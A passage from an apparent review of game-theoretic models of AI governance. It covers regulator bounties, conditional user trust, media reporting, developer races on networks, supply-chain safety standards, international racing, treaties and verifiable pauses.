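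Vigilant payments also require the government to discover what its regulators missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovers only a share q of the misses, a lax regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, and the payment must exceed 1/q for the regulator to gain from being thorough. A government that finds half the misses would have to pay more than 2, instead of more than 1. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government needs its own monitoring capacity, and they leave collusion between companies and regulators out of the model.

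In this model's dilemma zone, the rule itself is adequate, since companies obey it whenever a thorough regulator is watching. Enforcement fails because of how the government pays for it. The model has no users, so it can't be used to test whether customers could provide the missing incentive.

### A game with users in it

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, added users. Their model drops the race and has three populations, each of which learns by imitation. Users adopt an AI product or refuse it, developers work safely or unsafely, and regulators enforce the rules or don't. With the paper's main values, adoption leads to these payoffs:

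| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

A developer loses 0.5 by making its product safe, and a regulator loses 0.5 by enforcing the rules. A punished developer loses 1.5, and the regulator loses another 0.5 by punishing it. ε is the share of the normal benefit that a user gets from an unsafe product, and is negative if the product does the user more harm than good. If the user refuses, nobody earns anything, but safe developers and enforcing regulators still incur their losses.

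The rule is again adequate, because under enforcement a developer earns 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe. But a regulator earns more by not enforcing, whatever the others do, so regulators stop enforcing and developers become unsafe. Raising the fine on developers doesn't help, since nobody will impose it. Users adopt the unsafe products if ε is positive and refuse them if it is negative.

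### Paying regulators for each catch

Alalawi and colleagues describe their first remedy as rewarding regulators that do a good job. They model this as a bounty for catching an unsafe developer whose product users have adopted. A bounty of 2 raises a regulator's payoff from enforcing against an unsafe developer from 3 to 5, more than the 4 it gets for doing nothing. The regulator still loses 0.5 by enforcing against a safe developer.

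If users keep adopting, the result is a cycle. Regulators enforce when developers work unsafely, and enforcement makes developers work safely. Enforcing then becomes unprofitable, so regulators stop and unsafe work returns. The bounty collapses in the regulatory market but not here, because here developers can't see how hard a regulator is working before they choose. A regulator that starts enforcing therefore catches some of them.

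The payoffs also determine the averages over a cycle. Regulators gain from enforcing when the unsafe share of developers is above

enforcement cost / (bounty − cost of punishing) = 0.5 / 1.5,

so on average a third of developers are unsafe. Developers gain from safety when the share of regulators that enforce is above 0.5/1.5, the cost of safety divided by the fine, so a third of regulators enforce. Doubling the fine would halve the share of regulators that enforce and leave the share of unsafe developers unchanged. This is the "paradox of penalties", a standard result about inspections that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies to AI models trained to solve problems and audit each other. To reduce unsafe work in such a game, a government has to make enforcement cheaper or more rewarding.

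When unsafe products harm users, the bounty can fail altogether. If users have stopped adopting, no bounties are available, so regulators don't enforce and users have no reason to return. (Alalawi and colleagues also list a state with trusting users, safe developers and no enforcement as stable in this case. That appears to be a slip, because a developer in that state would gain 0.5 by dropping its precautions.)

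*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) reports a similar failure in a game between AI companies, users and a government. When rewards and penalties were both weak, cooperation failed from all 64 starting points. Because both were weak, this result can't show whether the rule or the reward for enforcing it caused the failure.

### Users who trust only when regulation works

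The other remedy in *Trust AI Regulation?* relies on users who know each regulator's record and adopt a product only if its regulator enforces the rules. The regulator's funding of 4 comes from adoption, so it loses the whole sum if it stops enforcing. This gives it a reason to enforce the rules even when every developer is safe. An outcome where users trust, developers are safe and regulators enforce is stable if enforcement costs less than this funding and the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

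Such users can also help bring trust to a market that has none. They lose nothing by waiting while no regulator enforces, so their strategy can spread by chance. The first regulator to enforce then gets their business. With an enforcement cost of 0.5, Alalawi and colleagues find that conditional trust leads to safe development regardless of the sign of ε or the size of the bounty.

When enforcement costs 5 and funding is only 4, regulators enforce only if a large enough bounty makes up the difference, and the populations' behavior cycles. When unsafe products are still somewhat useful, discerning users can end up worse off than naive ones, because they refuse products that would have benefited them. The failure comes from too little funding, and the researchers recommend public investment in the capacity to evaluate AI systems.

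This remedy relies on the strong assumption that regulators' reputations are accurate, public and free to consult. Users in this version of the model also can't trust blindly, and must either check the reputation or refuse the product. In a safe market, blindly trusting users would do as well as those who check, so blind trust could spread. By the payoffs above, regulators keep enforcing as long as the share of users who check exceeds the cost of enforcement divided by the funding. This threshold is one in eight when the cost is 0.5 and half when it is 2.

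The assumption that a regulator's funding depends on adoption matters just as much. A public agency with a fixed budget loses no money when users leave, so discerning users would give it no reason to work harder. A regulator funded through adoption does have that reason, but it also has a reason to look trustworthy without doing the work. The model rules this out by assuming that reputations are accurate.

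### Journalists who investigate developers or regulators

Somebody has to find out which regulators do their job. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, gave this task to a fourth population, the commentators, who include journalists and other opinion leaders. A commentator can pay for an investigation, which always gives a correct recommendation, or guess. Users follow the recommendations or refuse the product. (Researchers have also had language models play these games, for example in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025).)

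A correct recommendation improves a commentator's reputation, and a wrong one damages it. If all users follow the recommendations, investigating pays when its cost is below

probability that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained + reputation lost).

When guesses are wrong half the time, commentators have reason to investigate only if the reputation at stake is worth more than twice the cost of an investigation. They face the same problem as regulators, except that their reward depends on the audience eventually learning who was right.

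When commentators investigate developers, they can replace the regulator. An exposed developer sells nothing and loses 4 to save 0.5, which is a stronger deterrent than the fine of 1.5. In the stable safe state given by the paper's equations, commentators report honestly, users follow their reports, developers are safe and regulators do nothing. (The text instead describes a state with unsafe developers and active regulators as stable, which contradicts the paper's table.) Regulators in the safe state have no reason to prepare for a time when the reporting gets worse.

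When commentators investigate regulators instead, they give users the information about regulators' reputations that conditional trust requires. Safety is then stable if commentators profit from investigating, regulators from enforcing, and developers from working safely under the threat of a fine. This arrangement can fail in more ways, since it breaks down whenever enforcement costs more than the regulators' funding.

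Balabanova and colleagues suggest that reporting on developers could substitute for regulation where there is none. Their model supports this only for products that are dangerous to their buyers. Buyers have no selfish reason to refuse a product that serves them well but harms others, so reporting the harm wouldn't reduce sales.

### When users must pay to check

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* removes the regulator and makes users pay for reliable reporting. Once good reporting has made developers safe, users save money by adopting everything without reading the reports. Unsafe developers then return to exploit them, and the reports become worth buying again. These cycles include long periods of safe development, but they don't always start. Of about 1.17 million starting points, 38.6% ended with unsafe developers and no adoption. In simulations of smaller populations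 with some random experimenting, users and developers could escape that state.

*Trust or Check?* models users who deal repeatedly with the same developer and choose how often to check its work. One set of simulations used a fine of 0.1, far below the safety cost of 0.5. When the checking cost was low, developers became safe anyway. At a checking cost of 0.5 per round, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped adopting and developers became unsafe.

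Repeat business can make developers safe even though the fine is weak. Over ten rounds, a safe developer's payoff averages 3.5 per round. An unsafe developer averages 3.9 with a user who never checks, but only 0.39 with one who leaves after the first round. Safety is therefore the better choice if slightly more than one user in ten checks. However, checking lowers a user's own payoff while the deterrent protects everyone, so each user would do better to leave the checking to others. Safe development with users who never check is stable only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety and someone has a reason to impose it.

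## Unequal developers and rules that cover only some of them

Even a motivated regulator cannot inspect every developer at once, so it must choose which ones to inspect first. The race models described so far offer little help with that choice because their developers are identical. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead give some developers many more rivals than others, and Laufer and colleagues study two companies that work on the same product one after the other.

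### Racing only against neighbours

Cimpeanu and colleagues place developers on a network. Each developer races separately against each of its neighbours, adds up its payoffs from those races, and copies only those neighbours. Developers are either always safe or always unsafe. Because β is 1, they nearly always copy a neighbour that earns more.

| Network | Developers | Rivals per developer |
|---|---|---|
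| Well-mixed population | 100 | all 99 others |
| Square lattice | 1,024 (32 × 32) | 4 |
| Scale-free network | 1,000 | 4 on average, very unequal |

A scale-free network grows one developer at a time. Each newcomer links to two existing developers and tends to pick those that already have many links, so a few developers end up as hubs with dozens of rivals while most have only a handful. In a second version, a developer's rivals are also likely to be rivals of each other. The researchers used ten networks of each type and ran 25 simulations on each network.

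The lattice changes almost nothing, except that a little safe development appears just below the upper edge of the dilemma zone, where the well-mixed population has none. The results are much the same when each developer on the lattice has eight neighbours.

In short races, safe development spreads at much lower setback probabilities on scale-free networks than in the other populations, especially when a developer's rivals also compete with each other. But the dilemma zone doesn't disappear. Near its lower edge, most developers are still unsafe, and Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that rules remain necessary there.

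### Why hubs matter

The payoffs show how a hub can spread safety, though the paper does not include these calculations. In the usual short race, with a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback probability of 0.6, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn 30.6 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 60.5.

Suppose a safe hub has 40 links, half of them to safe developers, and earns 1,056 in total from its races. An unsafe neighbour with four links earns at most 242, even if all its rivals are safe, so it copies the hub.

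Neighbours copy an unsafe hub for the same reason, but their copying lowers its income. Once all its neighbours are unsafe, it earns 40 × 30.6, or 1,224. A safe hub whose neighbours have all become safe earns 2,040. If the two hubs are linked and compare incomes at that point, the unsafe one will copy the safe one.

The order of events matters, because an unsafe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 1,822, far more than a safe hub with the same neighbours. A safe hub needs 24 safe neighbours out of 40 to earn more than an unsafe hub whose neighbours are all unsafe. At a setback probability of 0.4 it needs 36, and at 0.2 even 40 are not enough. This fits the simulations, in which hubs lead the change to safety when the risk is high and scale-free networks do not help when the risk is low.

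Two hubs that have each converted their neighbours are in effect comparing an all-safe population with an all-unsafe one, which is also the welfare comparison. Scale-free networks therefore tend to favour whichever behaviour pays developers more collectively. In long races with low risk, that is unsafe development, and Cimpeanu and colleagues find more of it on these networks, sometimes even at risks where safety would pay better. (A caption in the paper states that the networks reduce unsafe work in long races too, which doesn't fit this finding.)

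### Making the hubs safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues then forced some developers to always act safely, starting with the one that had the most links and continuing until they had fixed a tenth of the population. In a short race with a setback probability of 0.5, unsafe work fell sharply as they fixed the most connected developers and then levelled off. When they fixed the same developers in reverse order, there was no sharp early fall. In a well-mixed population, fixing 10% of developers had very little effect on the rest.

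At a setback probability of 0.1, where developers gain more from unsafe work, it declined more gradually. The researchers therefore argue that regulating a few hubs is a fairly safe choice when nobody knows the risk.

That argument fails in long races. With a detection probability of 0.6, fixing the single largest hub as safe, just 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe. This held at both a setback probability of 0.3, where developers earn more from safety, and 0.1, where safety lowers each developer's income by about 13%. The payoffs again suggest why. Inspectors remove unsafe products so often that a safe developer earns 2.04 against an unsafe rival, while two unsafe rivals earn 1.16 each at the lower setback probability, including their tiny share of the prize. A safe developer with four links still earns too little in total for an unsafe hub to copy it, but a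 hub that cannot abandon safety earns 2.04 in each of dozens of races at once, so its neighbours copy it.

Results in the paper's supplement also qualify the claim that a small minority is enough in short races. Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed the behaviour of only a tenth of the high-degree developers and tried to strengthen their influence, either by adding a speed bonus to their payoffs or by giving them so much money that neighbours would always copy them. Both measures helped only slightly.

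Subsidies can also go wrong. Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, studied a funder that rewards cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma on unequal networks. Careless rewards often led to the cooperators' downfall, and the resulting cycles used up the funder's budget.

### Are links a fair stand-in for money?

A hub in this model is rich because it competes in many races. It works no faster than a developer with two links and takes no larger share of any market. Extra computing power, by contrast, would presumably make a company faster in every race without giving it more rivals. The number of links therefore represents how many markets a company competes in better than it represents the company's wealth.

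The result also holds only if developers judge success by total income. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, scale-free networks behaved almost like the lattice. In the example, an unsafe developer with a few safe rivals then scores 60.5, while a safe hub can score at most 51, so small developers no longer have a reason to copy the hub. Companies that look at return on investment instead of total profit would be closer to this version.

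Costs matter in a similar way. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) found that unequal networks help cooperation when the cost of taking part in each interaction is low, but lose their advantage when it is high. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, however, reports that cooperators do far better if each has one fixed cost spread over all its links. A safety method that a company develops once and uses in every product would resemble that case. Such a method would help less in a short race, where safety mainly means lost speed.

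The copying rule is also open to doubt. Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, used a different rule for changing strategy and found that random networks could support more cooperation than scale-free ones. People also don't seem to imitate others the way players in the model do. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) analyses experiments in which more than 600 people played a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice and on an unequal network. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, put people's observed behaviour into a model and found that the shape of the network made no difference. Companies may copy successful rivals more than people in a laboratory do,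 but the simulations are built on that assumption and cannot test it.

Cimpeanu and colleagues go further and suggest making links more unequal to ease the race, which seems premature. In *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does best at moderate inequality. And if the leading AI companies all compete with one another, the well-mixed population describes them better than a network of a thousand developers does, however unequal the rest of the industry is.

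### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer and colleagues treat the company that builds a general-purpose model and the company that adapts it as partners in a supply chain, not rivals in a race. Neither gets a prize for finishing first, and if either quits, both earn nothing. Safety also brings in revenue, whereas in the simulated race it only adds costs and delay.

The simplest version, in the 2025 preprint by Laufer and colleagues, leaves out performance. The builder brings the product to a safety level x, and the adapter then raises it to a final level y. Revenue is equal to y, and the builder gets a share δ of it. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so their profits are

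builder: δy − x²

adapter: (1 − δ)y − (y − x)².

Suppose the builder and the adapter split the revenue equally. Each extra unit of safety then brings the adapter half a unit of revenue. Whatever the builder has done, the adapter adds 0.25, because adding more would cost more than the extra revenue it brings. The builder faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

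Now suppose a rule requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this. But if the builder stops investing in safety, the adapter has to supply all 0.4 itself. It still earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is better than quitting. The builder saves its entire cost and earns 0.2, more than before. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Without the standard, the builder couldn't have done this profitably, because the adapter would still have added only 0.25. The standard guarantees the builder that the adapter will make up the difference.

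A standard of 0.3 would have no effect, because half of 0.3 is less than the 0.1875 the builder already earns. Standards between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. A regulator trying to improve on current practice would aim above 0.5, but one that wrote current practice into law with some margin for error could easily land in this range.

### Why standards on both companies can help them

The next table gives the outcomes of several standards, calculated from the same formulas:

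| Minimum for builder | Minimum for final product | Builder's safety level | Final safety | Builder earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict standard on the adapter alone doubles safety, but the builder contributes just enough to keep the adapter from quitting and takes all the profit. A standard on the builder alone cannot backfire, but it shifts profit to the adapter, and a minimum above about 0.68 would make the builder give up the product.

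With standards of 0.5 and 1, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than without rules. Each company pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so without rules both invest less than would maximize their joint profit. That profit is highest when each contributes 0.5, as the two standards require. The companies couldn't reach this outcome by promising to contribute 0.5 each, because once the builder had done so, the adapter would earn more by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that such companies might ask for regulation themselves.

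The paper compares the weak standard to Amazon's use of delivery contractors. Investigators have documented the strict terms Amazon set for these contractors and fatal crashes involving them, while Amazon maintains that the contractors are responsible. Some labour regulators want to hold both Amazon and its contractors responsible as joint employers, which resembles setting standards for both builder and adapter.

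### How general is backfiring?

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs take this form and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule, some weak standard backfires. They don't prove that the loss is large. If the two companies can renegotiate their shares after learning the standard, and choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, the range in the example shrinks to between about 0.44 and 0.5, and safety can fall by at most 12% instead of 25%. In their own simulations of bargaining, standards backfire only in a narrow range and with modest effects, while a wider range benefits both companies. They present their results as evidence that these outcomes are possible, not as advice on particular laws.

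They also leave competition among adapters to future work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one builder that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. Accidents cost these companies money, and both they and the builder can pay for more safety training. In this model, weak standards on the companies never backfire.

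Tsoy attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues model costs, bargaining and competition, but the formulas suggest a more specific explanation. An agency in Tsoy's model has a target level of safety and fills any gap the builder leaves, with or without a rule. A standard below that target therefore gives the builder no new reason to cut back. The adapter in Laufer and colleagues' model adds a fixed amount, so only a rule can make it fill the gap. Whether a weak standard backfires in practice may depend on which kind of adapter is more common, and neither paper has data on this.

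Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The builder may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not cover the full value of its safety work. The model excludes catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers.

### Which developers should a rule reach first?

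In a short race where developers copy the highest earners and a few have far more rivals than the rest, a rule should start with those few. It needs to cover most of them, because constraining only a small fraction did little. In a long race with low risk, starting with them leads to over-regulation fastest, at least when only developers' income counts.

Regulating only a few developers at first achieves much less if all developers compete with one another. If a rule covers one of two developers in the short race with a setback probability of 0.6, the other takes the prize and averages 60.5, while the covered developer earns 1.8. Their average is about 31, almost the same as when both are unsafe. One fewer developer exposes outsiders to setbacks, but the winner is still unsafe, so the rule has to cover every developer that could win.

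In Laufer and colleagues' supply-chain model, regulators should set the builder's standard first because it cannot backfire. They should then set the adapter's standard above the safety level the product already reaches. Tsoy's model supports a different order. If the agencies are also investing in safety, a moderate standard on the builder leaves final safety unchanged because the agencies cut their own spending to match. Only a standard above the agencies' target makes the product safer, whichever company has to meet it.

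Both supply chain models assume that the adapter can make up for whatever the builder leaves undone. For dangers that only the builder can fix, the case for starting with the builder is stronger than either model implies. Neither model supports selecting developers by revenue, as some current laws do, unless revenue is a good guide to which companies others copy or build on.

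## Races between rivals with no enforcer above them

A rule that covers every developer who could win the race needs an enforcer with authority over all of them. No government has such authority over another's AI programme, so some researchers have modelled races between a few rivals, often states, with no enforcer above them. These models use equilibrium analysis, in which each player chooses the best reply to the others instead of copying whoever earns more.

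### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known of these models. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

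A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than seeing a rival win. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, it has just added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

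se/μ = 1/n, which means s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, weak teams take the most risk, and s = x/(en − e + 1). If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader then sets its safety level at the gap divided by e, which is just low enough that the second team doesn't try to overtake it. With μ at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

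| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's carelessness only does damage if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams, so each has less reason to be careful. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

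In this model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish benchmark scores and watch their rivals' scores are now closer to the public case, in which every team knows every team's capabilities.

### What rivals know about each other

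The highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let two states compete under the same rules except that a higher score only improves a state's chances. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10. The risk of disaster generally rises with m, because cutting corners is more likely to settle the matter.

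When information is public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and openness is more dangerous above that. The difference isn't always large. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% for these values under either secrecy or openness.

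The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. With the same values, no information and a race that the higher score always wins, the risk is 20% if only the winner's precautions matter and 56% if both states' precautions matter equally. In the second case, each state takes less care because part of the benefit goes to its rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, hoping to discourage the United States. American officials believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers give one historical case for each of the four combinations of secrecy and distance between rivals. These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but they don't test it, because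 the researchers chose them to illustrate the model.

### When safety knowledge backfires

States can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that move through three levels of knowledge, with some chance of moving up in each round. Each can see how much the other knows. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, from the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. At the third level, deployment is safe and certain to work.

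A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by its enmity, e. In one example, e is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster, and one state starts a level ahead. Stafford and colleagues plot the overall chance of disaster, and the percentages in the last column were calculated with the same values.

| Risk from deploying the most powerful version | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
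|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 17% | most powerful | most powerful | most powerful | 18% |
| 17% to 20% | weaker | waits | most powerful | 9% to 10% |
| Above 20% | waits | waits | weaker | 4% |

Suppose researchers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% and share their methods with both states. The states are no longer frightened enough to wait, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from 4% to 17%. Even reducing the danger to 5%, the lowest value in the example, leaves that chance slightly above the original 4%.

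This is a reason to be careful about which safety knowledge to share, and when, but it applies only to states that are holding back. Where enmity is high, states may already be deploying their most dangerous systems, in which case making those systems safer simply helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest waiting to share until an advance removes a large part of the risk, or working on a weaker version that states could use instead. Their results describe the best case, because they examine the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several.

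In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard gambles on its inferior technology when enmity is high and the technology still has a decent chance of working. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so a close race is less dangerous than an unequal one. When enmity is moderate, the laggard prefers to wait, and its catching up raises the risk. Contrary to the high-enmity result, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk is greatest when the states are level, at least when information is public. The results differ because catching up in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives the laggard the knowledge to deploy a given version more safely, whereas in the other model the laggard only gets a better chance of winning by cutting safety slightly.

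### Are two rivals worse than five?

A more recent model reverses the result that more teams mean more danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players choose how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions give a player a better chance of winning the prize, unless the loosest version exceeds some unknown limit, in which case a catastrophe hits everyone.

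All players end up equally reckless. Anyone more careful than the most reckless player gives up strength without making the world any safer. How reckless they all are depends only on the player that values winning most, so persuading the others to care more about safety does not change it.

With a moderately decisive contest (Polborn's α at 1), a player that loosens its restrictions by 1% raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one rival, 0.16 against four and 0.09 against nine. The danger to its own survival hardly depends on the number of rivals. A contest between two players is therefore the most dangerous, at least if players value winning much less than survival. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams increases the danger because only the winner's carelessness matters, so a team that is unlikely to win is unlikely to be harmed by its own carelessness.

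Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which finds that more competitors increase the danger. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies moves more of it into speed. When the number of companies passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help in some versions of the model. A competition authority deciding whether to allow a merger between AI companies would first need to know which of these models describes the industry, and so far no evidence settles that.

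### A treaty between a leader and a laggard

States that cannot appeal to an enforcer can still make an agreement that each has reason to keep. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study one based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Under the agreement they study, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, both race from then on.

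In the paper's main example, a round of research costs 1 and yields a discovery 40% of the time. Each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then earns 1 per round forever, and the loser loses 4 per round. Ordinary discoveries also bring income. Each state that does research causes accidents that cost both states an average of 0.25 per round. Income is worth 5% less for each round it is delayed.

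The next table shows what each side would gain by openly breaking the treaty, in units of one round's research cost. The amounts are calculated from these payoffs and match the paper's results on who would defect.

| Discoveries between them | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Laggard's gain from breaking the treaty | Leader's gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +4.1 | −3.3 |
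| 2 | 24% | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | −5.8 | +0.5 |

Both rivals keep the treaty only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to keep sharing. Lower stakes make agreement harder. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, the leader won't share at any distance.

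### How likely must detection be?

At a distance of two, the treaty holds as long as each side can see what the other is doing. But the laggard might do research in secret while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. It can't use what it finds without revealing the secret work, but it can wait until it has caught up a little and then race openly. In Stafford and Trager's version, accidents expose secret research. The calculation below uses their payoffs but assumes a fixed chance of exposure in each round, after which the leader immediately stops sharing.

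| Chance of exposure in each round | Laggard's gain from secret research |
|---|---|
| None | +8.3 |
| 10% | +4.5 |
| 25% | +1.8 |
| 45% | about 0 |
| Certain | −2.2 |

The laggard therefore cheats unless the chance of exposure reaches about 45% per round. The threshold is this high because the treaty has no fines. At worst, a cheat ends up in the race it could have started anyway, which would leave it only 2.2 worse off than complying. If the chance of exposure is 25% per round, it stays hidden for about four rounds on average, long enough to make one or two discoveries. Inspections would not save the treaty at a distance of one, because there the laggard gains by leaving openly.

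For some other parameter values, Stafford and Trager find that the laggard never gains from secret research, even though nobody monitors it. This happens, for instance, when transformative AI is far off or accidents are very harmful. The leader can also cheat by hiding its discoveries. Requiring it to share something every few rounds can sometimes solve that problem, but the deal may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing left to share.

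Paying the laggard to stay out is less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. If the laggard stays out, the gap grows and the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard able to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to honor the deal.

The nuclear case gives this theory some support. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while about 40 could build them, and the treaty guaranteed civilian help only after countries without weapons demanded something in return. But alliances also discouraged proliferation, and some of the studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. Another weakness of the AI version is that the leader keeps developing the dangerous technology. With one state doing the research instead of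 two, accidents fall by half but don't stop.

### Pauses that both sides can verify

A pause would stop both sides, so the main worry is a sudden return to racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI hardware, compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning. An agreement that relies on verification alone may look unstable on this measure, since a state could comply until the day it defected. But the more an agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more a state loses by ending it.

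*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) combines Gan's model of a takeoff with a game in which two countries decide at public review dates whether to continue a pause. Deterrence is temporary in this game, but verified safety research makes it last longer. As in the treaty above, detection must be quick enough for the other country to respond before the defector's lead decides the race. The game includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the information a country reveals by letting inspectors see its work. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this omission could matter in either direction, since inspections might reveal a gap too wide to close or a very narrow one.

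### How much depends on copying?

Stafford and Trager object that the model of Han, Pereira and colleagues, in which developers copy one another, leaves out strategic choice. A simple test of how much this matters is to replace the imitators in the original short race with far-sighted players. With the usual payoffs and a setback probability of 0.2 or 0.6, these players do best by cutting corners whatever their rival does. They would therefore be unsafe at both probabilities, just as imitators are, and a rule would affect their payoffs in the same way.

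The two approaches differ when the setback probability is above about two thirds. In that range, safe and unsafe development are both equilibria, but copying leads to safety only above 0.78. If players find the least dangerous equilibrium, as Stafford and colleagues assume, no rule is needed anywhere in the range. Under a more pessimistic assumption, a rule would be useful even above 0.78.

Most of the other disagreements come from the payoffs. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if all teams choose the same safety level s, their average payoff is s × (1 − e(n − 1)/n), which is highest when s is 1. Enforcing full safety can't make the teams worse off on average, however low the enmity, so there is no over-regulation. This is because the teams as a group gain nothing from finishing sooner, and precautions hurt a team only by setting it back in the race. The copying model produces over-regulation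 because it makes the opposite assumptions, and far-sighted players would face it too.

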